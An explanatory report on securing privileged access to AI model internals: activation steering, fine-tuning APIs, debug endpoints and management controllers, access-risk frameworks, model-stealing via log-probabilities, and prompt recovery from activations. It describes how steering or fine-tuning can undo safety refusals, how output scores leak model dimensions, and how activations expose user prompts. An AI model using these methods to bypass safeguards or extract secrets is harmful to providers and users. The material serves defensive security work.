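# Securing privileged access to the internals of AI models

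## What privileged access is and how it compares with hardware maintenance modes

Most people who use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can only send it text and read its replies. Privileged access is any power over the model beyond that. A person or program with privileged access may be able to read the numbers the model computes while it processes a request, change those numbers during the computation, retrain the model on new data, or send commands to the server that hosts it. Engineers need these powers to find faults, monitor a running model and adapt it to new uses. An attacker can use them to copy information the provider keeps secret or to get around protections that stop ordinary users.

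Makers of computer hardware have had a similar problem for decades. Chips and servers have maintenance modes, which are states or ports for testing and repair that bypass the normal protections. People who secure AI models can learn from the long public record of how manufacturers lock these modes and how the locks fail, though the two cases differ in important ways.

### How a transformer turns text into probabilities

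Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first step replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A series of layers then revises the lists. Inside a layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's list by itself. Both add their results to the list, so for one token the step from layer ℓ to the next amounts to

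h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + attention's addition + the MLP's addition

This running list is the residual stream. Its entries are activations, a term for any numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. Activations differ from request to request. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does to the activations. The weights stay the same until someone trains the model again.

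After the last layer, the model multiplies the final list by an "unembedding" matrix to get one raw score for every token in the vocabulary (*One Token Can Be Enough*, 2026). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Their natural logarithms, about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, are the log-probabilities, which some interfaces return along with the text. The gaps between them equal the gaps between the raw scores, so a customer who receives log-probabilities already sees a little of the model's internal arithmetic. The serving software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

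Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that concepts such as sentiment, truthfulness and refusal often correspond to directions in the space of a model's activations. A refusal direction tracks whether the model will decline a request. The safeguard therefore consists of the same kind of numbers that a person with privileged access can read and change, rather than a separate module that an engineer could lock.

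### The four channels

The first channel is reading activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in for vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine (software that runs a trained model efficiently). The plug-in saves selected internal states without changing the model's output, which the paper calls passive programming. The paper lists ordinary, mostly protective uses: detecting prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model will process), estimating whether an answer is a hallucination, and ranking documents by relevance.

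The plug-in can also alter the states it captures, which Ko and colleagues call active programming. The main example is steering, the second channel, which pushes a model's behaviour in one direction by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs.

The standard vLLM package allows neither. Ko and colleagues say that inference engines drop features that were programmable during development to make the model cheaper to run. Nobody designed this restriction as a security measure, and a plug-in removes it. An individual request can then override the configured steering method, strength, layers and vector, so an operator who installs the plug-in has to decide whose requests may include these settings.

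Fine-tuning, the third channel, changes the weights. A customer uploads examples through a fine-tuning API, and the provider continues the model's training on them. The customer can use the resulting model but never receives its weights. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the product in these terms and also announces that it is ending. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI notified developers that it was changing the availability of its self-serve platform, which no longer takes new users. Existing customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's developer forum. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will stay in service until OpenAI deprecates their base model.

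The fourth channel runs through the server. An endpoint is an address where a server accepts a particular kind of command, and model servers often have endpoints for debugging and management as well as the one that handles users' requests. vLLM's documentation lists development endpoints that report the server's configuration, clear its caches, put the engine to sleep or execute arbitrary internal procedures. It warns that these "should never be enabled in production". It also warns that the server's API key, the password that customers send with each request, protects only certain paths, and that many other sensitive endpoints have no authentication.

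Researchers classify attackers and testers by how much of a model they can access. Black-box access means inputs and outputs only, white-box access means the full internals, and grey-box access covers the wide range in between. In *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026), a study of steering as an attack, the grey-box adversary can read activations, add bounded offsets to them and see intermediate token probabilities, but cannot inspect the weights, compute gradients or train the model. A customer with a fine-tuning API also has grey-box access, but with nearly the opposite abilities.

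### Steering in three numbers

The usual steering rule is a single addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is a number that sets the steering strength. A common way to obtain v, described in *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), is to collect one set of prompts showing the behaviour to encourage and another showing the behaviour to suppress, average the model's activations over each set, and subtract the second average from the first.

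Take formality, and pretend that the residual stream has only three numbers per token. Suppose the activations average (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) over a set of formal letters and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) over a set of casual messages. The difference is v = (0.8, −0.2, 0). The third number is the same in both sets and drops out. Now a user sends an unrelated question, and at the chosen layer the activation for one token is h = (0.3, 0.6, −0.1). With α = 0.5 the steered activation is

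h′ = (0.3, 0.6, −0.1) + 0.5 × (0.8, −0.2, 0) = (0.7, 0.5, −0.1)

The later layers take these numbers as input, and if v captures formality, the answer should read more like a letter. With α = −0.5, the result is (−0.1, 0.7, −0.1), and the push is toward casual language. A real model has thousands of numbers instead of three, and the operator normally adds αv at many token positions.

The effects of the addition are harder to work out. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) splits the effect on the final scores into a direct part and a remainder. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the term αv is still there at the end and contributes directly. The remainder covers all the ways the later layers react to the altered input. Only the direct part follows from the vector. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that one fixed vector can have different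 effects in different contexts, because the result depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation that follows.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists steering methods that scale or rotate activations instead of adding to them, and others that steer only under certain conditions. *One Token Can Be Enough* describes a method that rotates the activation toward a direction without changing its length, so a monitor that checks only for unusually large activations would miss it.

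Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so once the operator stops adding the vector, the next fresh request runs on the original model. Within a single response, however, steering earlier tokens also affects later ones, as *One Token Can Be Enough* notes, because later tokens draw on earlier ones through attention. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, which affects every later request to the fine-tuned model, without further action, until the provider withdraws that version. A defender can detect retraining by comparing the weights with a trusted copy, but steering shows up only in the running software, its configuration and its logs.

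### The JTAG debug port

JTAG is named after the Joint Test Action Group, which formed in 1985 to develop a way to test circuit boards after manufacture. The engineering body IEEE standardized the method in 1990. A JTAG port is a few pins on a chip that connect to a chain of internal registers, which an engineer can use to inspect what the chip is doing. Software developers also use the port because, as Arm's *Securing the debug interface of your devices* (2022) explains, debugging software on a small chip requires low-level access to the hardware, including system registers and memory. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, says that a debugger with an unrestricted port can halt the processor, step through a program and access permitted regions of memory.

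Access through a debug port bypasses the protections that apply to a device's ordinary users. MITRE's *CWE-1191*, an entry in a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses, gives the example of a home router with a sound login prompt and well-protected credentials. Someone who connects to the router's open debug port can, without logging in, pause the device, read and change its data, and extract its firmware, the built-in software that runs it.

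Manufacturers can disable the port permanently by blowing fuses inside the chip, or they can require authentication. MITRE advises that the chip should also clear keys and other secrets from its registers when it enters debug mode. Some manufacturers only hide the pins in the inner layers of the circuit board, which MITRE treats as a workaround for a missing lock. Arm considers simple passwords inadequate and describes a challenge-response exchange, in which the engineer's tool must return a valid cryptographic answer to a challenge from the device. A cloud service can issue the necessary tokens to authorised developers on demand. Silicon Labs' *AN1428* describes such a design for the company's SiWx917 chip. The chip's debug function is off by default, and the holder of the firmware's private signing key can generate a token that reopens it in the field.

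Blocking all maintenance access can disable functions the manufacturer needs. Digi, which makes embedded computer modules, documents a chip whose fuses can block every security-sensitive JTAG function, but recommends against using that setting. Digi uses one of those functions, a test of board connections called boundary scan, in its own manufacturing, and losing it could interfere with the handling of returned products. The company instead advises customers to disable debugging and leave boundary scan available. By default, JTAG is fully enabled on the chip.

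Access controls can also be present but faulty. MITRE reproduces two such designs from a hardware security competition. One placed no limit on wrong password attempts, and the other checked only 32 bits of a 512-bit secret. MITRE also distinguishes a port that lacks authorisation from one that gives admitted users the wrong level of access. People reviewing access to a model's internals can use the same distinction, because who can get in and how much they can reach once in need separate tests.

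### The server's management controller

A baseboard management controller, or BMC, is a small computer inside a server, with its own firmware and network connection. Data centres hold thousands of machines, so administrators use the controller to monitor temperatures and power draw, change settings, update firmware and recover a machine that will not start, all remotely. The controller runs independently of the server's operating system. In guidance published with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, NSA (2023) noted that the controller's capabilities persist even when the server is shut down.

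An intruder who controls a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can disable Secure Boot, the check that a machine starts only with trusted software, and can manipulate data on attached storage. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* notes that the company's DGX H100 AI servers rely on BMCs. NVIDIA's security researchers examined a firmware package widely used in data centres, found 18 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for nine of them. From the controller, they gained access to the server's operating system without any user's credentials.

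The recommended protections are mostly network controls and routine upkeep. NSA and CISA advise owners to strengthen credentials, monitor the controller's integrity, install updates and put its connections on a separate virtual network. NVIDIA also advises them to log the controller's activity, treat changes in its firmware or login behaviour as possible signs of attack, and ask vendors how they build and test the firmware.

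Many owners do not follow this advice. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records a flaw in AMI's widely used BMC firmware that let attackers bypass authentication remotely. CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025 and set a three-week deadline for fixing it. In August 2026, HD Moore, a researcher at the security company runZero, presented more than a dozen new flaws. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that a scan by Moore found 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet, 54% of them with at least one of these flaws. A second survey, of more than 120,000 controllers inside corporate networks, found a critical vulnerability in 29%. Many of the new flaws require an attacker to log in first, which lowers the danger somewhat. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists affected products from Dell, HPE, Supermicro,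 Fujitsu and others, and its main advice is again to take the controllers off the public internet.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Privileged access to a model is most like a hardware maintenance mode in that both operate beneath the usual interface. A JTAG port sits beneath a device's login prompt, and a BMC sits beneath the operating system and the security tools that run on it. Steering sits beneath the model's text interface. *Noise Out, Bias In* says that software hooks that alter activations leave the weights and prompts unchanged, so an audit of either would not detect them. A filter on the model's output could still catch the problem, but only from the resulting text.

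AI models, like hardware, also need a maintenance channel. Ko and colleagues argue that providers want to patch models while they run, because taking a deployed model out of service to retrain it would badly disrupt everyone who depends on it. The provider in *Noise Out, Bias In* can reduce bias through the same interface the attacker uses, by reversing the sign of the intervention. Removing the channel would also remove this means of repair, which is the same difficulty Digi has with boundary scan. In both fields, the workable solution is to keep the channel closed by default and open it to an authenticated person for a defined job.

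The comparison with JTAG is limited because an attacker usually needs to be physically near a JTAG port, while steering settings can arrive in a network request. Most channels into AI models are more like the management controller in this respect, and the controller has the worse security record of the two. MITRE's advice to clear secrets on entering debug mode also doesn't carry over well. A chip can still be worth debugging after it erases its keys, but a model can't run without its weights, which are most of what a thief would want.

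The comparison fails once the right person has opened the channel. An engineer who changes a register through JTAG can check the result against a specification of what that register does, even though chips have errors and engineers misread specifications. Most of a model's activations have no comparable specification. Korznikov and colleagues steered a Llama model with a feature that an interpretability tool had labelled "Portuguese". The steering had its intended effect, but the model also complied with a harmful request that it had previously refused. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on benign data weakened safeguards. Perfect access control would have allowed both changes, because the people making them had permission and meant no harm. Authentication establishes who made a change, but finding out what the change did requires testing the model's behaviour afterwards, and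 hardware practice offers little guidance on such tests.

### Who could misuse the channels

Customers have the narrowest privileges, typically access to log-probabilities or a fine-tuning API, but there may be a great many of them, and the provider knows little about most. Insiders, such as engineers who maintain the serving software, may be able to use every channel. They have legitimate reasons to do so daily, which makes misuse hard to distinguish from normal work. Outside evaluators may need to read or alter a model's internals to test its safety, sometimes inside protected hardware that prevents them from obtaining the weights. These evaluators could leak what they learn, and attackers could also target their accounts and computers.

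Component suppliers may never log in to the systems that use their components. The BMC firmware that NVIDIA examined came from an outside vendor and ran on machines across the industry. Steering vectors now spread in much the same way. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026) reports that platforms such as Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, host many ready-made vectors, which users load as third-party plug-ins. Someone who steals credentials gains their owner's privileges, and the system's records will attribute the thief's activity to an authorised user.

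AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions such as running code or calling other software, may hold their own credentials and can misuse them without anyone inside the organisation intending it. If an agent processes a web page or file that contains hidden instructions, its next command to the server may in effect come from an outsider. Ko and colleagues include detecting this among the uses of their plug-in, which depends on privileged read access to the model's activations. The plug-in reads the activations before the agent acts and estimates the probability that the next action follows an injected instruction.

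## Listing the access channels and ranking their risks

Before a provider can limit privileged access, it needs a list of every channel into the model other than the text interface. Different teams often own these channels, and some go unnoticed because they came with software that engineers installed for other reasons. The provider can then rank the channels by risk and deal with the worst first.

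### What to record about each channel

The inventory should have a row for each channel that records what a person can read through it, what they can change, who can reach it, whether the effect persists and how the provider revokes access. Reading and changing need separate entries because one tool may do both. For example, the IBM plug-in that Ko and colleagues describe can save a model's activations or alter them, and a single entry for "research plug-in" would not distinguish the two.

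The entry on who can reach a channel should cover contractors and their computer systems as well as the provider's staff. In April 2026, a group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. The group reportedly used the model without touching its internals, but a similar route could lead to a privileged channel. Fortune also reported that the group still had access. According to Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Anthropic later said it had revoked that access.

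A person's access and the effects of using it can end at different times. Since 2 July 2026, OpenAI customers who have not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer start training jobs, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. They can still use the models they trained earlier, although OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to shut down on 23 October 2026. An inventory therefore needs separate revocation entries for the ability to train and for the trained models.

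Revoking read access stops future reading, but the provider can't recover what someone has already copied. Revocation can also be incomplete. Switching off vLLM's development mode closes its debugging endpoints, but vLLM separately lists a command that updates the model's weights. This command does not depend on development mode, and the server's API key does not protect it. A provider that recorded only "debug mode: off" could still have an open channel for changing the weights.

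### Three levels of access for evaluators

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three access levels for outside evaluators who test a model before release. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to study it.

At AL1, the black-box level, evaluators can query the model and read its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before an answer. They can also test versions from different stages of training and "helpful-only" versions that were never trained to refuse harmful requests, and they can switch off the input and output filters. They can therefore do considerably more than an ordinary customer, even without seeing the model's internals.

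AL2, the grey-box level, adds log-probabilities, control over how the software picks tokens, the safety filters' responses, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. AL3, the white-box level, adds full access to activations and to gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its error. Evaluators at this level can also define the error that fine-tuning reduces and inspect the safety filters directly. Evaluators get at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3.

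Charnock and colleagues designed the levels around the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The levels give developers and evaluators a common shorthand, but they are too coarse for an inventory of access channels. For example, AL2 includes both log-probabilities, which a customer can only read, and fine-tuning, which changes the weights.

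The label "grey-box" is also unreliable. Charnock and colleagues count some access to activations as grey-box in their general overview but leave activations out of their list for AL2. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, uses the term for access to logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, but not to the model's internals. An inventory that names the channel avoids this confusion.

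### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has published a more detailed tool. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates most combinations of access type and risk type as high, medium or low. It draws mainly on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individual experts, which together involved 39 people. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026.

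The paper's summary mentions six types of access and a later chapter mentions seven, but the matrix itself has eight rows:

- queries to the model
- reading its internals
- changing its internals
- configuration
- training data
- evaluation data and results
- the tools and environment around the model
- computing infrastructure

The columns cover seven risk categories, plus weaponisation, which the paper treats as a possible outcome of the others. The table below gives the ratings for the two rows on internals.

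| Risk | What happens | Reading internals | Changing internals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model theft | An adversary obtains a working copy of the model | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | An adversary learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model | Medium | Not rated |
| Model manipulation | An adversary alters the model or its safety controls | Not rated | High |
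| Safety bypass | An adversary gets around the safety controls, for example with a jailbreak | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | An adversary uses the model to cause real-world harm | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive information leaks through human or technical error | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | An adversary obtains an evaluator's credentials | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access stays active after its approved period and someone exploits it | Not rated | High |

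A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and the attack would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps meaningfully, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent. The ratings measure how much a channel helps an attacker, not how often attacks happen or how much damage each would do.

Read access has a high risk rating for theft because this row includes the weights, and anyone who can read all of them can copy the model. The weights can also leak by mistake, such as from badly configured cloud storage. Hurel and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

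### Why write access ranks highest

Write access has four high ratings out of seven, more than any other row of the matrix. Hurel and colleagues rank write access above every other type because an adversary who has it can tamper with the model's behaviour directly. Someone with read access has to turn what they learn into a separate attack.

The paper's distinction between jailbreaks and manipulation adds a second reason. A jailbreak tricks an unchanged model and its effect ends with the session, whereas manipulation changes the model itself, so it persists and affects everyone who uses the model afterwards. If the provider forgets to revoke an evaluator's write access, the evaluator can also keep changing the model after the work is over.

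Steering does not fit this distinction neatly. It ends when the operator removes the vector, but while active on a public service it can alter the answers that every user receives. The inventory's entry on persistence records this difference, but the matrix does not, because it puts changes to activations and changes to weights in a single row for write access.

There is a reasonable case for ranking some read access first. A provider that discovers a malicious change can restore the weights from a trusted copy, but it can't make leaked weights secret again. Hurel and colleagues allow for such disagreements, calling their ratings "merely indicative" and open to change in a particular context. A company that fears theft most should rank access to its weights first.

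### How much weight the ratings can bear

The ratings are expert judgments, and the paper does not publish individual scores, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed or whether AI developers and evaluators rated the same access differently. Google funded the work, and RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* lists one member from Google and one from Google DeepMind. Google has an interest in the subject because it decides how much access evaluators get to its own models. The paper states that its views are not necessarily Google's, and the taskforce also included people from evaluators such as METR and FAR.AI, who have reason to want more access.

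Some of the threats are hypothetical. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary of an event in May 2026, describes separating existing threats from potential ones as a major challenge. Citations in the matrix show how much evidence supports each concern. Four of the six high ratings for internals have a citation. The two without one are access persistence through write access and accidental exposure through read access, though the LLaMA leak is at least relevant to the latter.

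The paper's example of access persistence is a contractor that left a folder of guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's AI open to anyone. This was a configuration error with no evidence of malicious use, and it doesn't show an evaluator's account staying active after its approval ended. The high rating is still plausible, but it is based more on reasoning than on recorded incidents.

Some of the evidence on manipulation comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download. WormGPT, a tool for criminals, used the open model GPT-J 6B, and a study the paper cites on undoing safety training used Llama 2-Chat 70B. These cases show that retraining can remove safeguards, but they are weaker evidence of how easily an evaluator could remove them through a closed provider's fine-tuning service, where the provider may inspect the data and the resulting model.

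The two frameworks appear to conflict over fine-tuning, partly because they concern different users. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 access, which includes fine-tuning, is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that existing safeguards can probably handle those that remain. The RUSI matrix puts fine-tuning in its most dangerous row. However, the matrix rates what an adversary could do with the access, while Charnock and colleagues consider evaluators under contract who work through a controlled interface. A provider can accept both judgments if it checks that those controls are in place.

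Two of the matrix's cells may understate the risk. The matrix gives no rating for access persistence through read access, yet an attacker could still use a forgotten account that can read weights to steal them. It also rates ordinary queries only medium for model theft, although the paper's definition of theft includes distillation, or training another model on the target's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for this purpose. Queries were the primary mechanism in those campaigns, which would justify a high rating under the paper's own definition. Unlike stealing the weights, however, distillation gives the attacker only an imitation of the model.

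The matrix covers only independent researchers and evaluation companies with access to closed models, so it leaves out government regulators, law enforcement and open models. It also concentrates on human actions, so it does not rate the risk of an AI agent misusing its own credentials. For open models, *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, is a better starting point. CyberScoop reported that its scale runs from fully closed to fully open models and includes downloadable ones.

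The matrix also doesn't rate combinations of channels, though Hurel and colleagues note that different kinds of access can compound one another. This omission matters more as evaluators move inside AI companies. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. An evaluator with that access would fall under several rows of the matrix at once.

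### Ranking four channels at a fictional provider

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells access to one closed model. Its engineers find four privileged channels and record them as follows.

| Channel | Can read | Can change | Who can reach it | Does the effect persist? | How to revoke it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probabilities | Scores for the five likeliest tokens | Nothing | 4,000 customers | Customers keep any scores they save | Remove the scores from replies |
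| Fine-tuning API | Replies of the customer's trained version | Weights of that version | 150 customers | Yes, until Larkfield deletes the version | Block new jobs and delete trained versions |
| Steering tool | Activations | Activations on a research copy | 12 engineers and one contractor | Steering stops with the tool, but saved activations remain | Close the accounts and delete saved data |
| Server debug mode | Server configuration | Any engine function, including loading weights | Anyone on the internal network | New weights stay until someone replaces them | Switch the mode off and restore trusted weights |

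Larkfield begins by matching each channel to the matrix. The matrix wasn't designed for this, since most people using these channels are customers or staff, but its ratings still suggest what each channel could enable. Log-probabilities belong with queries, which rate high for safety bypass and medium for theft. The high rating mostly reflects what people can do with prompts alone. Log-probabilities add information about the model, including clues to its architecture, so Larkfield provisionally treats this channel as medium risk.

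The fine-tuning API counts as write access, and the steering tool counts as both read and write access. Both start with a high rating for write access. The high rating for theft through read access overstates the danger of the steering tool, because the tool never releases weights. Debug mode falls under computing infrastructure, the only row in the matrix with a rating in every column, including high for credential compromise and access persistence. It also counts as write access because it can load new weights.

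Three channels now start at high risk, so their order depends on the rest of the inventory. Debug mode comes first because anyone on the internal network can use it without logging in, and a change could affect every customer. The fine-tuning API is second because 150 outside organisations can use it to make lasting changes, although each change is confined to one customer's version and Larkfield can delete it. The steering tool is third, with only 13 known users and no connection to the public service. Log-probabilities come last because nobody can use them to alter the model, even though they are available to the most people.

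This ranking differs from the order that Charnock and colleagues' access levels would give. Fine-tuning ranks second and log-probabilities fourth, although both belong to AL2. Steering ranks below fine-tuning, even though it requires the access to activations that appears at AL3, because few people can use the tool and it affects only a research copy.

The ranking depends on facts that can change quickly. If an engineer connected the steering tool to the public service, one wrong setting could affect all 4,000 customers, so the tool would rank above the fine-tuning API. If the contractor's project ended, Larkfield would have to close the contractor's account, which is a reason to use the expiring credentials that Hurel and colleagues recommend. If Larkfield switched off debug mode, it could remove the first item from the list, but only after an engineer had checked that no other endpoint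 on the server could load new weights.

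## Limiting what activations and log-probabilities reveal

Larkfield ranked log-probabilities last among its four channels, but read access can still do harm. Someone who collects a model's log-probabilities or activations may be able to work out facts about the model that the provider keeps secret, or reconstruct text that users typed. These leaks need different limits because extracting facts about the model usually takes many thousands of responses, while one small file of saved activations can expose a user's prompt.

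### How output scores revealed the width of OpenAI's models

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) presents the first attack to extract precise internal details from commercial language models. The researchers had only a paying customer's access, which let them send prompts, receive log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and use logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the score of any token the customer chooses.

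The attack works because a model's width, the number of entries the residual stream has for each token, is much smaller than its vocabulary. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of about 128,000. Because the model computes every token's score from the same 8,192 entries, the scores can't all vary independently. A model with a width of two and a vocabulary of three, for instance, might turn its final activations (a, b) into the scores a, b and a + b. A customer who saw all three scores in a few responses could tell that the third always equals the sum of the first two. Only two scores vary independently, so the width must be two.

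In full-size models too, the number of independent directions in the scores can't exceed the model's width, and with enough varied prompts it almost always reaches that limit. Carlini and colleagues checked this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model, where the count stopped growing at 2,048, the model's width.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tested five of its models that were available on 1 January 2024. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for $1 or $2 each. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also recovered the entire final layer of ada and babbage, up to an unknown linear transformation, for $4 and $12. They did not try this on the other three models, but estimated that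 it would cost $2,000 and $8,000 for the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The stolen information was of limited use. A model's width gives a rough idea of its total size, which competitors might like to know, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. The attack matters more as a warning about interfaces, because it combined two features that seemed harmless.

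OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests, as one defence, forbidding customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request, since having both made the attack about ten times cheaper. OpenAI had similarly stopped customers in 2023 from combining log-probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt back to them. Hiding log-probabilities while keeping logit bias would only have slowed an attacker. The most efficient attack without log-probabilities needed 3.7 queries for each score it recovered, compared with 0.25 when the interface returned five log-probabilities.

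### What researchers have learned since

Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) report in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that interfaces that return token probabilities have become increasingly rare. They studied a stricter interface, which returns the order of the tokens without any scores. On open models, they approximately recovered the final layer from complete rankings. A provider that hides the scores but returns a long ranking therefore still leaks information about that layer. Returning only a sufficiently short list of top tokens prevented the attack.

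Log-probabilities also have a legitimate use in identifying models. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) showed that a model's scores lie on a high-dimensional ellipse determined by its final layers. When the paper compared outputs from four families of open models, the true source's ellipse always fitted best, by several orders of magnitude. If a provider gave an auditor the ellipse, the auditor could check which model had produced an answer without seeing the prompt or the rest of the weights.

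This signature is hard to forge. The researchers reconstructed the ellipse of a tiny model with a width of 64, but the work needed to fit an ellipse grows with the sixth power of the width. A model with a width of 8,192 is 128 times wider, so fitting its ellipse would take about 4.4 trillion times as much work. They consider such a fit infeasible for production models with known methods.

Log-probabilities can reveal hidden text as well. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that recovers hidden prompts from the log-probabilities a model produces over several steps of its answer. Its rate of exact recovery was two to 3.5 times that of earlier methods, and in one case the rate rose from 17% to 60%. The method also worked on system messages, the instructions an operator places before the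 user's text.

### Recovering prompts from activations

Activations reveal more than log-probabilities do. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in standard transformers, the kind behind chatbots, two different prompts can produce the same final activations only if the model has weights that ordinary training has zero probability of producing. In principle, the activations therefore identify the prompt.

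An attacker who has the model's weights and the activations for every token at one layer can also recover prompts in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 100 of their 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds each. They also recovered all 50 of a set of shorter prompts from compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and recovered 99.7% to 100% of them perfectly at six layers between the first and the 26th. Shuffling the activations, which three published privacy schemes had relied on, gave almost no protection.

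Larger models and longer prompts are also vulnerable. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) reports recovering 88.4% of tokens in airline reviews from Llama-65B, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with an F1 score of 86.88 out of 100, a measure that penalises both missing and wrong tokens. They recovered none of their longest prompts word for word from this model, but the errors often left the meaning clear, as when "friend" became "boyfriend".

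An outside evaluator of a closed model would normally receive activations but not the weights. Dong and colleagues studied this case, treating a safety auditor as the possible attacker. The auditor collected activations for prompts it chose and used them to train a separate model to turn activations back into text. On Llama-3.3-70B, this approach scored 90.75 on mental-health questions but only 60.44 on coding problems, which differed more from the training text. Withholding the weights therefore does little to protect users' prompts when the attacker can guess what kind of text they contain.

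Exporting only deeper layers doesn't solve the problem either. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, recovered 84.7% of the tokens in medical notes from layer 4 of LLaMA-2-7B and 81.1% from layer 16. Dong and colleagues recovered 53% of short prompts exactly from layer 2 of the chat version of that model, but only 4% from the last layer. Thomas and colleagues' success at layer 26 of other models suggests that this drop may reflect the attack method more than a loss of information.

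More computation can also make an attack much more accurate. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) raised their rate of exact recovery from 66.9% to 97.5% by searching longer and checking more candidates. They recovered content words almost perfectly, and most of their errors were in common function words. They tested only GPT-2 with ten-token prompts, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. A provider should still be cautious about citing a failed attack as evidence that its stored activations are safe.

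### What noise and compression can do

A provider could alter activations before releasing them. Noorbakhsh and colleagues compared several ways of doing this when a user's device runs the first four layers of a model and a server runs the rest. The table shows their results for medical notes on LLaMA-2-7B. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so higher perplexity means a less useful model.

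| Treatment of the activations | Tokens recovered | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.1% | 17.3 |
| Light Gaussian noise (0.1) | 68.7% | 21.4 |
| Heavy Gaussian noise (0.5) | 26.7% | 4,222 |
| Light Laplace noise (0.1) | 61.1% | 31.5 |
| Compression to 256 dimensions | 82.6% | 26.5 |
| Trained privacy adapter | 53.7% | 60.1 |

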